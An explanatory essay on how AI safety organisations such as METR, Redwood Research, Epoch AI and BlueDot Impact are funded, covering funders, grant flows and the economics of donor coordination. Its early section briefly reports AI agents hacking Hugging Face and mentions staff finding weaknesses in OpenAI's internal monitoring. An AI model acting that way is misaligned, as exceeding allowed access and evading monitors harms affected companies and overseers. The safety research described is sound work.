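# How AI Safety Organisations Are Funded and How Their Funders' Interests Are Aligned

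## What AI safety organisations do and who pays for them

An AI safety organisation is a body, usually outside the AI companies, that works to reduce serious harm from advanced AI through research, testing, policy work or training. It pays closest attention to the frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Safety organisations get most of their money from donations by a few foundations and wealthy individuals. Governments fund some of the work, clients pay for a little of it, and the frontier developers contribute money or free use of their models.

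### Four organisations and the people who use their work

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer on their own, to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. For most of its history it measured what agents can do, from small code edits to autonomous AI research. More recently it has also studied whether agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain them. METR writes for governments, the public and the developers whose agents it studies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot risk assessment, which METR's *Why donate?* lists among the organisation's main outputs. METR's *Updates* for October and November 2026 include outside reviews of two sections of an Anthropic risk report.

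Redwood Research, also a nonprofit, develops methods for controlling AI systems even when they act against the people who run them. It works with governments and advises AI companies; Redwood's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* names Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Redwood and METR sometimes work together. In August 2026 Redwood's chief scientist and two METR staff members published an investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In October the two organisations reported on a three-week exercise in which one employee from each looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new ones.

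Epoch AI collects and publishes data on where AI is heading. It runs a public tracker of data centres and built FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics for AI models, with OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists clients that include the European Union's AI Office, a British ministry, Google DeepMind and the investment firm Bridgewater. Epoch is a borderline safety organisation. It takes no side on whether AI progress is good, does not lobby, and acknowledges that many of its projects may help advance the technology. Safety funders still pay for its work because they want somebody to keep an accurate public record.

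BlueDot Impact started in 2021 as reading groups in Cambridge and now offers free online courses in AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity, which more than 10,000 people have taken. According to its *About us* page, its alumni work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and many other places, so a frontier developer may hire someone whose training a foundation paid for. BlueDot has also given out $12.6 million in grants.

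### Why so little of this pays for itself

Much of what these organisations produce is a public good, meaning that people can benefit without paying and one person's use does not leave less for others. For example, a legislator, a journalist and a rival developer can all read METR's review of an Anthropic risk report for free. If the review leads Anthropic to fix a fault, people who have never heard of METR are safer too. BlueDot's courses are only partly a public good, because BlueDot could charge students for a place but cannot charge the public for any harm its graduates later prevent.

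Some AI safety organisations earn money from work commissioned by individual clients. Epoch AI aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants do, to avoid accidentally subsidising its partners, and spends any profit on its mission, mainly its public research. Most of its money, however, comes from grants and donations. METR has a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office, which supplies a small part of its income. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it makes heavy use of free tokens from them (tokens are the units in which developers measure model use).

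Grants can be unrestricted, supporting the organisation as a whole, or restricted to a stated purpose. In April 2025 Epoch received an unrestricted grant of $8.5 million from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, which was called Open Philanthropy until recently. In March 2026 the same funder gave Epoch a restricted grant of $2.74 million for the data centre tracker. The distinction is less sharp than it sounds, because a restricted grant can also free up general funds. If Epoch would have used those funds to build the tracker anyway, the grant in effect released $2.74 million for something else.

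A donor choosing where to give needs to know the marginal value of a gift, which is the good done by the next dollar an organisation receives rather than by its average dollar. Redwood's published papers are evidence of what its average dollar achieves. But Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports a recommendation of more than $70 million for Redwood over two years, so the marginal value of another donor's $10,000 now depends on what Redwood would do with it on top of that sum.

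The counterfactual effect of a gift is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. For example, in August 2023 four people gave $143,000 through Manifund, an online platform for funding AI safety projects, to start an organisation called Timaeus. Timaeus grew and later merged with Resolution, a new alignment research organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) presents this as a success of its grantmaking, and it may well be one, but the gift's counterfactual effect depends on what the founders of Timaeus would have done if they had been refused. If another funder would have stepped in a month later, the $143,000 only let Timaeus start a month sooner. Manifund was also raising money when it gave this account, and a few successes reported without the failures don't show what the average early grant achieves.

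An AI safety organisation can be a public benefit corporation instead of a charity. Such a corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic is one. In September 2026, the company Mercor announced a $5 million safety research fund that accepts applications from public benefit corporations, universities and nonprofits.

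### The main funders

The table follows the 1 November 2026 edition of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Amounts are in US dollars, staff means full-time equivalents working on AI safety, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | 75 | Mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz |
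| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | 3 | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | 18 | Major donors whom it advises, and its own funds |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | 11 | Source not given; seeks no donations and also invests for profit |
| Astralis Foundation | – | $100M | 12 | More than a dozen donors, none dominant |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | 10 | Jaan Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Dustin Moskovitz |
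| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | 2 | Tallinn, Moskovitz, two smaller funds and individuals |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | ~$15M | $40M | 1 | Several donors |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | 2 | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | 1 | Grants, including $25.6M from Coefficient Giving |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | – | ~$10M | 2 | Jan Beckers, a German technology investor |
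| Manifund | $6M | $8M | 2 | Donors who use its platform |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | 1 | Seed money from its predecessor, the Long-Term Future Fund, and donors |

Added up, the columns come to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Neither sum is the field's budget.

Some money appears twice in the table. Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot, which also makes grants. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund sent $2.77 million through Manifund in the first ten months of 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026 and distributed its last $3.7 million or so, most of it through Lightcone Commons and about $0.9 million to the Transformative AI Fund. Manifund judges that this double counting hardly changes the overall picture, and the amounts support that. But the table's thirteen rows represent considerably fewer than thirteen independent donors, because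 Moskovitz's money funds Coefficient Giving as well as 2026 grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons.

A larger weakness of the 2026 column is that much of it rests on plans. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down. Macroscopic plans to give "up to" $100 million across all its focus areas, including animal welfare. Astralis had mobilised a little over $60 million by August and hoped to reach $100 million by the end of the year. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's own estimate, which starts from the $130 million or more in grants that the foundation was finalising in June. These four rows total $650 million, about 35 per cent of the column. Small rows can also be too low. Manifund expected $11 million from BlueDot Impact by projecting two of its grant programmes to the end of the year, but BlueDot already reports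 more than that, nearly all of it awarded in 2026.

Published records do not fully show who pays for AI safety organisations, because funders leave some of their funding out. Coefficient Giving's public database omits the $160 million for Resolution. Trace, Manifund's database of past grants, itemises only 9 per cent of the $47 million it attributes to the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Manifund describes Trace's totals as best guesses for funders that do not report their giving.

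A foundation may also count a grant when it commits the money, while the recipient may count it when the money arrives. Coefficient Giving reports a $68 million renewal for Epoch over three years, while Epoch lists $22.7 million from the same funder in October 2026. That is almost exactly a third of the total and looks like the first year's instalment. Sources also differ on what counts as AI safety funding. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, sorted the 89 organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for money in 2025 and put 86 per cent of the funding under AI, whereas Manifund's table counts all of it.

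The table covers only grantmakers of a certain kind. It omits the £27 million that UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has gathered for alignment research from governments, donors and developers, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. It also omits the computing power, valued at $250 million over five years, that the chip maker Nvidia promised in October 2026 for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

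The staff count column is fairly reliable. It sums to 140 people, more than half of them at Coefficient Giving. The count leaves out part-time evaluators, whom the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons also rely on, but even so, a small group directs most of the field's philanthropic money.

### The budget then and now, against the developers'

Three years earlier the sums were far smaller. Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023, later updated) put Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending in 2023 at about $46 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's at $30 million and the Long-Term Future Fund's at $4.3 million. Together, these three funds at the centre of the field spent roughly $80 million. His later count for 2024, which added a US government programme and some grants from developers, reached $111.2 million.

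The budget appears to have grown fivefold from this total to $566 million in 2025, but part of the increase comes from a difference in definitions. McAleese counted $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy in 2024, using a narrow definition centred on risks from very advanced AI. Open Philanthropy's own figure for that year is $168 million, which includes security work and the training of new people. Using that figure would raise the 2024 total to about $216 million, and the budget would still have grown to roughly two and a half times that size in 2025.

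The field was tiny compared with the AI developers. McAleese put DeepMind's expenses, excluding its other activities at Google, at about $1 billion a year, roughly twelve times what the three funds spent on safety in 2023. By then OpenAI had raised over $11 billion from investors and Anthropic over $7 billion. The developers also did their own safety work. McAleese estimated that the safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture, would cost $32 million a year to run as nonprofits, with a range from $19 million to $54 million. He guessed the size of each team and doubled a typical salary to cover overheads. He thought the estimate was probably too low, since a company spends much more on computing than a charity can.

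The 2026 column of Manifund's table, including plans and repeats, totals about a tenth of the $18 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic had raised at the time of the overview. The comparison is rough, because a company spends what it raises over several years. It also overstates the safety field's relative size, because it compares this year's giving with the developers' capital of some years ago, and Coefficient Giving cites "unprecedented revenue growth" at frontier companies among its reasons for hurrying.

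### One dollar from donor to researcher

Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who made his fortune as a founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana, give through a foundation, Good Ventures. They rely on Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, to find and assess recipients. Good Ventures awarded BlueDot $25,649,888, which it records as general support over three years, made on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Global Catastrophic Risks"* dates the grant to June 2025.

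General support lets BlueDot's managers decide how to spend the dollar. They can spend it on course staff, on the campus they are building in San Francisco, or on grants to other people. If they choose grants, they must also choose between programmes. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* lists 84 career transition grants totalling $5.3 million, an average of about $63,000 each, which pay people to move into safety or biosecurity work full-time. BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants* lists 1,362 awards totalling $4.3 million, an average of about $3,200 each. Applicants for rapid grants fill in a form that takes about fifteen minutes and get an answer in about five days.

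BlueDot Impact's *We’ve given out $50,000 in rapid grants* reports that most of the programme's first 77 grants paid for computing power and API credits (prepaid access to a company's AI models), typically a few hundred dollars at a time. Recipients used them to test models, train small ones and repeat earlier safety experiments. Some of the grant money may therefore become revenue for the frontier developers whose models the researchers examine.

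In practice, nobody can trace the money this neatly. BlueDot has raised $71 million in total, the 2025 grant is a little over a third of that, and unrestricted grants are pooled. The same donor's money can also start reaching the same recipients by a different route. Coefficient Giving used to run its own programme for people changing careers. In May 2026 it began assessing applications jointly with BlueDot but kept the final decision, and in September it handed the programme over to BlueDot with a grant to support it. Career changers who would once have received Coefficient Giving's money directly now get it from BlueDot, whose staff decide whom to fund.

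## Why donors who share a goal still leave it underfunded

People who pay voluntarily for a public good, such as Epoch AI's data centre tracker, tend to spend less on it than it is worth to them collectively. In the standard account, which the economist Paul Samuelson gave in 1954, spending on such a good should continue until the next dollar spent is worth only a dollar to everyone combined. Hammond explains in *The Economist as Social Physician* that Samuelson saw no practical way to reach that level. People can hide how much they value the good in the hope that others will pay for it, which economists call free riding.

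### Three payers and one public good

Suppose Rosa, Sam and Tess all benefit from spending on AI safety, and G is the total spent, in millions of dollars. Rosa values that total at 10 · ln G, Sam at 6 · ln G and Tess at 4 · ln G, also in millions. The natural logarithm, ln, rises more slowly as G grows, so each further million does less good than the one before. Its slope is 1/G, so the next dollar is worth 10/G dollars to Rosa, 6/G to Sam and 4/G to Tess.

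If each acts alone, Rosa gives until G = 10, where the value to her of another dollar, 10/G, has fallen to 1. Another dollar is then worth 60 cents to Sam and 40 cents to Tess, so neither gives anything, although it would be worth two dollars to the three of them together. Their joint optimum is G = 20, where 20/G equals 1, so voluntary giving produces half of the optimal amount.

In *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018) prove the general result that under purely private giving, only the person who cares most about the next dollar influences the total. Among N people with identical preferences, giving stops when the next dollar is still worth N dollars to the group. The shortfall therefore gets worse as more people benefit, which is a problem for work that benefits nearly everybody.

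Raising total funding from $10 million to $20 million would cost $10 million and bring the three donors about $13.9 million of extra benefit (20 · ln 2). Rosa would receive only $6.9 million of that benefit, so she would lose by paying the whole difference herself. Sam would receive $4.2 million and Tess $2.8 million. All three come out ahead if Rosa pays $5 million more, Sam pays $3 million and Tess pays $2 million. Sam would reject dividing the full $20 million in proportion to their valuations, as 10, 6 and 4, though that may look fairer, because he would pay $6 million for $4.2 million of extra benefit. He would rather go on letting Rosa pay, and her willingness to give $10 million on her own weakens her bargaining position.

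Even the agreement that benefits everyone is fragile, because Sam gains by breaking it. If he keeps his $3 million while the others pay, the total falls to $17 million and he loses just under $1 million of benefit.

The shortfall arises only if each donor counts less than the whole benefit. Donors needn't be selfish in the usual sense, since Rosa's 10 can include her concern for strangers. If she cared about Sam's and Tess's benefits as much as they do, she would value spending at 20 · ln G and give the full $20 million, if she had it. Donors who share the goal of AI safety still weigh it differently against other causes and against keeping their money, and those differences cause the shortfall.

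### When one gift displaces another

If Sam gives $4 million anyway, Rosa cuts her gift to $6 million, because she still wants a total of $10 million. Total spending doesn't change, so Sam has in effect given Rosa $4 million. Economists call this crowding out. Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and time, call it funging, from "fungible". If Sam gave $12 million, Rosa would give nothing and the total would rise by only $2 million.

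The best-known general result is that of Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*. If a small amount of wealth moves from one contributor to another, the total supply of the public good does not change. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, give a short proof, which runs as follows. A contributor can treat other people's gifts as part of her own means, because they already buy some of what she wants. Her choice of G therefore depends on the sum of her wealth and the others' gifts, and it rises with that sum. For contributor i, write hᵢ(G) for the sum at which she wants exactly G. Adding this up over all n contributors counts everybody's gift n − 1 times, so

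total wealth of contributors + (n − 1) · G = h₁(G) + h₂(G) + … + hₙ(G).

The equation includes only the contributors' total wealth, so redistributing wealth among them doesn't change G. If a dollar moves from one contributor to another, the recipient gives a dollar more and the other gives a dollar less.

According to *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007), if a state taxes each donor a fixed sum and spends the money on the cause they support, donors cut their gifts by the same amount and the cause gains nothing.

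The theorem has limits. It covers only transfers among people who give both before and after, as Faias and colleagues stress. They also describe an example by Cornes and Sandler in which money from non-givers does help. Only one of three people gives, and each of the others hands her a dollar. Being $2 richer, she gives somewhat more, and if the increase is worth over a dollar to each of the other two, all three gain. (Rosa would not respond this way, because her valuation leaves her wealth out.)

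Crowding out also depends on donors' motives and on what they know about one another. *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017) points to "warm glow", the satisfaction people get from giving. If Rosa enjoys giving and cuts her gift only from $10 million to $8 million when Sam gives $4 million, his gift adds $2 million to the total. Barbieri and Malueg show that when donors hold private information, a gift can displace less than, exactly or more than its own amount. So the theory gives a strong reason to expect some crowding out, but no reliable figure for how much.

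AI safety donors probably hold back more than donors to most charitable causes when they expect others to give, because they tend to ask how much more money an organisation can use and what others plan to give. The field also resembles Andreoni's prediction that when there are many potential contributors, only the richest gives. Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72 per cent of the money given in 2025 in Manifund's table, though Dustin Moskovitz's wealth alone could explain that share.

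### The giver's dilemma

Crowding out does little harm if the displaced money goes somewhere just as good. Rosa may spend the $4 million she saved on another safety organisation that Sam also likes. Crowding out becomes a problem when Sam doesn't like the organisation she chooses.

In late 2014, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described this problem in GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”*. In his example, two donors, Alice and Bob, both want a charity to have the money it needs, and either could pay the whole sum. If Alice learns that Bob will pay, she does best to give nothing and use her money elsewhere, and the same is true for Bob. Neither has a reason to be honest about their plans, and each tries to wait until the other gives.

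Put the gap at $10 million, give each donor $10 million, and let both value a dollar spent on the gap at 1. Each rates a dollar spent on her or his own next-best use at 0.6, but a dollar spent on the other's at only 0.2. Alice's payoffs, in millions, are then:

| What happens | Gap | Alice's other spending | Bob's other spending | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob fills the gap | 10 | 6 | 0 | 16 |
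| They split it | 10 | 3 | 1 | 14 |
| Alice fills the gap | 10 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Neither gives to it | 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 |

Bob's payoffs mirror hers. If Alice were certain that Bob would never pay, she would fill the gap herself, because she would get 12 instead of 8. If she were certain that he was ready to pay, she would hold back, because she would get 16 instead of 14. If she is unsure and thinks he will pay with probability p, contributing is worth 12 + 2p to her and holding back is worth 8 + 8p, so she holds back whenever p is above two thirds.

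Each donor therefore wants to look unwilling to fill the gap. Alice can keep quiet about her plans, put off her decision until the end of the year, or spend her money elsewhere early so that Bob knows she has none left. *Philanthropic coordination*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how this goes wrong when both donors give to their second choices at the same time. Each counts on the other to fund the charity they both like best, and it gets nothing. The two payoffs add up to 28 if the gap is filled, whoever fills it, and 16 if it isn't, so Alice and Bob are risking a combined 12 in a contest over who gets 16 and who gets 12.

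The dilemma depends on Alice and Bob's disagreement about the next-best use. If Alice rated Bob's alternative at 0.6 as well, she would get 16 whenever the gap was filled, so she would not care who filled it. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, Michelle Hutchinson made the related suggestion that donors with similar values could pool what they know, pay for the shared favourite and choose the next-best use together.

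GiveWell faced this problem when advising Good Ventures, which expected to give GiveWell's recommended charities slightly more than all individual donors combined. GiveWell and Good Ventures decided to announce the grants before the giving season began. If Good Ventures had instead waited until the end of the season and topped up each charity to its target, it would have offset individual donors' choices of charity, so those choices would have made no difference. Individuals would also have had a reason to wait.

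A harder case involved a donor who planned to give $1 million to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative. GiveWell thought the charity should raise $6.3 million in total, while the donor favoured $8.3 million. If GiveWell cut its own recommendation by the amount the donor planned to give, the charity would end up with $6.3 million. If the donor had kept the plan secret until the giving season was over, the charity would have received $7.3 million. They settled on the midpoint, $6.8 million, so the donor's openness cost the charity $500,000.

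Two weeks later, in the second part of the post, GiveWell offered the same terms to anyone who disagreed with its targets. It would raise a target by half of that donor's gift. GiveWell expected few people to ask, and the five long-standing donors it consulted were not especially worried about the issue. But one reader commented that the policy made him more likely to wait until after the giving season.

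### When one mistaken funder is enough

A harmful project can go ahead for the opposite reason, because any one funder can pay for it without the others. Suppose that a team wants money to publish a method that it believes will help people defend AI systems, when in truth it would help attackers more. Every funder wants to pay only if the project does good. If each has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging it, a single funder would back it 10 per cent of the time. With N funders judging independently, the chance that at least one says yes is

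1 − (1 − p)ᴺ,

where p is now the chance that any one of them is wrong. For ten funders and p = 0.1 that comes to 65 per cent.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named the problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their examples, a project's true value is −1 and each person estimates it with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1. One person judges the project good about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one person does so is about 50 per cent in a group of four and 82 per cent in a group of ten. This bias arises even though nobody in the example is selfish or inclined to optimism, because the most favourable estimate determines whether the project goes ahead, and that estimate tends to lie further above the truth in larger groups. Their clearest historical case is Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two rabbits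 to Australia in 1859 when many others could have done so and had not.

The calculation assumes independent judgements, but AI safety funders don't judge independently. They talk to one another, share advisers and in some cases spend the same donor's money. If all ten relied on a single adviser, the chance of funding the harmful project would fall back to 10 per cent. But good projects would be rejected more often. If each funder wrongly rejects a good proposal half the time, then by the same arithmetic, ten independent funders would all reject it only about once in a thousand times. This is a strong argument for having many funders.

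Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the danger. Funders can share their information before deciding, or hold a vote and abide by it. A funder who cannot consult the others can estimate the project's value on the assumption that they have all considered it and declined. In their example, where the values of projects also vary with a standard deviation of 1, two people should each act only if they estimate the value to be at least 0.54. For four people, the threshold is about 1.

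Bostrom and colleagues also raise an objection to their own advice. Much of what people now regard as progress began with individuals who ignored their peers, and a vote among those with access to the Pentagon Papers would probably have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this its main argument against their advice. Bostrom and colleagues offer two possible explanations, which leave the historical question open: people may remember the successful mavericks better, and strong pressure to conform may have offset the curse in the past.

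Another funder's refusal is often weak evidence against a project, since that funder may have lacked time or had a different remit. It makes sense for a grantmaker to defer to others mainly when a mistake would be hard to undo, as with publishing a dangerous method. Most grants for courses, salaries or computing power don't carry that risk.

### Agreed shares

The obvious remedy for the giver's dilemma is for Alice and Bob to pay half each. GiveWell called a version of this "splitting", in which the large donor announces its fair share of each charity's gap, pays it and leaves the rest to others. Karnofsky discussed the idea with the economist Nageeb Ali, and GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali, May 9, 2016* (2016) records that Ali had not come across it before but thought it defensible. Because the large donor moves first, smaller donors can see how much is left to raise,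 and the large donor doesn't have to negotiate with each of them.

But nobody has to pay the rest either, and there is no obvious rule for what is fair. Ali mentioned the "1/n rule", under which each of n donors covers an equal part. It suits donors of similar size who know how many of them there are, but AI safety donors meet neither condition. *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* objects that a donor as large as Good Ventures probably has a larger fair share, and that GiveWell was treating other donors as opponents before they had given it reason to.

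*Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) describes a further weakness, which arises when gaps carry over from one year to the next. Suppose a charity needs $10 million and a foundation pays half of whatever is still missing each year. In the first year, the foundation pays $5 million and a small donor adds $1 million, leaving a gap of $4 million instead of $5 million. The foundation then pays $2 million instead of $2.5 million in the second year, and $1 million instead of $1.25 million in the third. If this continues and nobody else gives, the foundation eventually saves the full $1 million that the small donor gave.

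Ali and GiveWell also considered a mixture, in which the foundation pays half the gap, waits for others to give, then pays half of what is left. On a $10 million gap, if others give $s million, the charity receives $(7.5 + s/2) million. This guarantees it at least three quarters of what it needs, but each dollar from a small donor adds only 50 cents.

If a project can't start until every donor contributes, any one of them can block it, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. If five donors each independently have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing a good project, it will fail 41 per cent of the time. Some funders use a common procedure to avoid bargaining over each funding gap. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process, for example, calculates grants from the value evaluators assign to additional funding for each applicant.

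### Matching and assurance contracts

A matching donor promises to add a set amount for every dollar others give. New York City matches small contributions to election campaigns six to one, and many companies, including Anthropic, have matched their employees' donations.

Matching can work very well in the three-payer case. Suppose an outside sponsor adds a dollar to every dollar given. Rosa's dollar now buys two dollars of spending, so she gives until 2 · 10/G equals 1, at G = 20. She and the sponsor each give $10 million, and the total reaches the joint optimum. Rosa's gift is no larger than it was without the match, but the match works here by stopping her from withdrawing it. If the sponsor had donated $10 million with no conditions, she would have given nothing and the total would have stayed at $10 million.

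That depends on Rosa believing the condition. If she suspects that the sponsor will pay the $10 million whatever she does, she will again give nothing. The sponsor also has to choose the right rate. A one-to-one match is right here only because the three valuations add up to exactly twice Rosa's, and the sponsor cannot observe valuations that people have reasons to hide. Buterin and colleagues say that organisations set their matching rates largely arbitrarily.

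Faias and colleagues cite two more encouraging results. Liu proved that a small matching grant makes everybody better off if everybody already contributes, and Varian proved that two contributors can both gain by subsidising each other's gifts. Real donors may respond differently from those in the models. Ali told Karnofsky that economists had not settled whether a match increases the warm glow of giving, or whether people react to a one-to-one match by giving half as much. He also thought matching was a poor fit for GiveWell, because it would make Good Ventures' giving depend on other donors' preferences.

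An assurance contract needs no sponsor. Each donor pledges a sum on condition that total pledges reach a threshold, and everyone keeps their money if they fall short, as in all-or-nothing crowdfunding. Suppose Rosa pledges $15 million, Sam $3 million and Tess $2 million, with the threshold at $20 million. If Sam withdraws, the contract fails and only the $10 million that Rosa would give on her own is donated. He saves $3 million but loses $4.2 million of benefit, so he stays in. The same reasoning holds for Rosa and Tess, so the contract removes the temptation to withdraw that made their plain agreement fragile.

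A funding threshold does not settle how much each donor should pledge. Sam might refuse to pledge more than $1 million, expecting Rosa to make up the difference. Donors who expect nobody else to pledge have no reason to pledge themselves. With thousands of small donors, each can expect the total to reach the threshold without her, so free riding returns. Donors must also believe that a project will fail if it misses its target. If they expect a large foundation to rescue any good project that falls short, they can let the foundation pay.

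### Quadratic funding

Buterin and colleagues propose a matching rule that does not require the sponsor to know anyone's valuation. If person i gives cᵢ to a project, the project receives

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)².

Under quadratic funding, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations, and a sponsor pays the difference between that total and what the donors gave. A project with a single donor gets no match, because squaring the square root of one donation returns the same amount. If a hundred people give $1 each, the project receives $10,000, of which the sponsor pays $9,900.

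The rule leads selfish donors to the joint optimum. Person i gives until the next dollar of F is worth √cᵢ / (√c₁ + … + √cₙ) dollars to her. These fractions sum to 1 across all donors, which is Samuelson's condition. For Rosa, Sam and Tess, the total is again $20 million. Rosa gives $5 million, Sam $1.8 million and Tess $0.8 million, and the sponsor pays the remaining $12.4 million.

The first problem with quadratic funding is that the match contains a term for every pair of donors, so it grows roughly with the square of their number, and no philanthropist can cover that for long. Buterin and colleagues therefore propose a version in which a project receives a fraction α of the quadratic amount and 1 − α of the plain sum of gifts. The sponsor can lower α until the budget suffices, but donors in a large group then stop giving when the next dollar of funding would still be worth about 1/α dollars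 to the group, or four dollars at α = 0.25. *Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding* (2022) examines a variant that distributes only the sponsor's pool, in which a project can receive less than its supporters committed.

Pasquini (2020), in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements*, studied two quadratic funding rounds on Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software connected with the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. One round ran for 19 days in September and October 2020, the other for 16 days that December. In the main categories, the matching funds due under the formula exceeded the whole matching pool in less than four days, and in a few of them by the second day. From then on, projects were competing for shares of a fixed sum. Donors also tended to give very small amounts to many projects, which used up the pool faster.

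Pasquini also found that donors gave less when the pool could cover less of what the formula promised, as the theory predicts, though this correlation could have other causes. The pool's unexpected growth of 25 per cent during the earlier round was a better test, and donors did not increase their gifts. Pasquini's explanation is that the formula called for so much more than the pool held that the extra money barely changed the match on any gift. The result is therefore weak evidence of how donors would react to a match that they noticed.

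The other problem is collusion. Someone who gives $1,000 to her own project gets no match. If she instead gives $10 to each of 100 friends, and they donate it in their own names, the project receives $100,000 under the formula, including $99,000 from the sponsor. Buterin and colleagues assume that the sponsor can verify that each donor is a real, separate person, which would prevent her from inventing donors but not from recruiting friends.

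Two project teams can also back each other. On Gitcoin, Pasquini found that for every ten contributions team members made to other projects, at least two came back from the projects they had supported. This need not be collusion, because people who work on related software may admire each other's work. In AI safety, where many researchers know one another and have worked or trained together, a sponsor would find it hard to tell collusion from admiration.

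## How one large foundation decides, and what depending on it costs

Most of the AI safety field's budget depends on what Coefficient Giving's staff choose to recommend, and few donations pass through a matching formula. Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that when she and Dustin Moskovitz began giving, they found no infrastructure for rich people without fixed ideas about where to give. They worked with GiveWell to build a research and grantmaking operation that other donors could also use, instead of hiring staff for their own foundation, Good Ventures. That operation was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, when it became Coefficient Giving.

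### From first conversation to renewal

Most grants begin when a staff member spots a promising person or organisation, though Coefficient Giving also runs some open calls. According to its *Grantmaking Process*, the investigator then usually talks to the candidate and writes a short note for a manager or another senior colleague, who can stop the idea before anyone has asked the candidate for detailed plans. Staff often skip this step for renewals and for people who answered an open call. Certain senior staff can also recommend "discretionary" grants from a small pool without the standard approvals.

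A typical investigation takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the candidate's time. Complex or multi-year grants usually take four to six months. The investigator asks what the work is, why it would matter, what could go wrong and, to gauge the marginal value of funding, how the candidate would use grants of different sizes.

The investigator then makes a written case to a manager and senior leaders, who normally decide within a week or two. The grant has to clear what staff call the bar, which means doing more good per dollar than an extra dollar would do elsewhere. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger explains that the aim is to shift money between funds until an extra dollar does about as much good in each. The benefits of a malaria programme can be estimated in deaths averted, but AI safety has no comparable unit, so the decision depends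 heavily on the investigator's judgement.

Coefficient generally sends a grant recommendation to its own grantmaking entity or to an outside partner, such as Good Ventures or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which does the legal checks and pays the grant. More than 99.5 per cent of the grants that Coefficient's leaders have conditionally approved have gone through. In 2024 the median wait for payment after approval was 22 days for American nonprofits and 76 days for universities abroad.

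For most grants, the investigator checks in with the grantee about every six months, by phone or with a form, and Coefficient asks for written reports only where the law requires them. A renewal requires another investigation, which focuses on what the grantee has done since the previous investigation.

Investigators often know the people they assess. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires them to list relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and mentors whose interests might overlap with their grants. The legal team can then bring in an independent reviewer or remove the investigator from the case. This system depends on how well investigators report their own ties. The field is so small that a strict ban on knowing applicants would leave few people able to judge them.

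### Fewer sign-offs and bigger sums

In 2017, Open Philanthropy wanted its co-founder Holden Karnofsky and Tuna to understand and support the case for at least half of each programme officer's grantmaking, with looser tests for the rest. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving reported that a typical grant needed active sign-off from only one person besides the lead investigator, and that staff had shortened investigations and dropped steps for grants clearly above the bar. Staff took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

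When every reviewer must approve a grant, removing one lets through more good grants and more bad ones. Suppose reviewers judge independently, and each wrongly rejects 20 per cent of good grants and wrongly accepts 20 per cent of bad ones. Two reviewers will pass 64 per cent of good grants and 4 per cent of bad ones, while three will pass 51 per cent and 0.8 per cent. If most rejected grants would have funded useful work and failed grants mostly waste money, two reviewers are better. For projects that could do serious harm, a third may be worth the delay.

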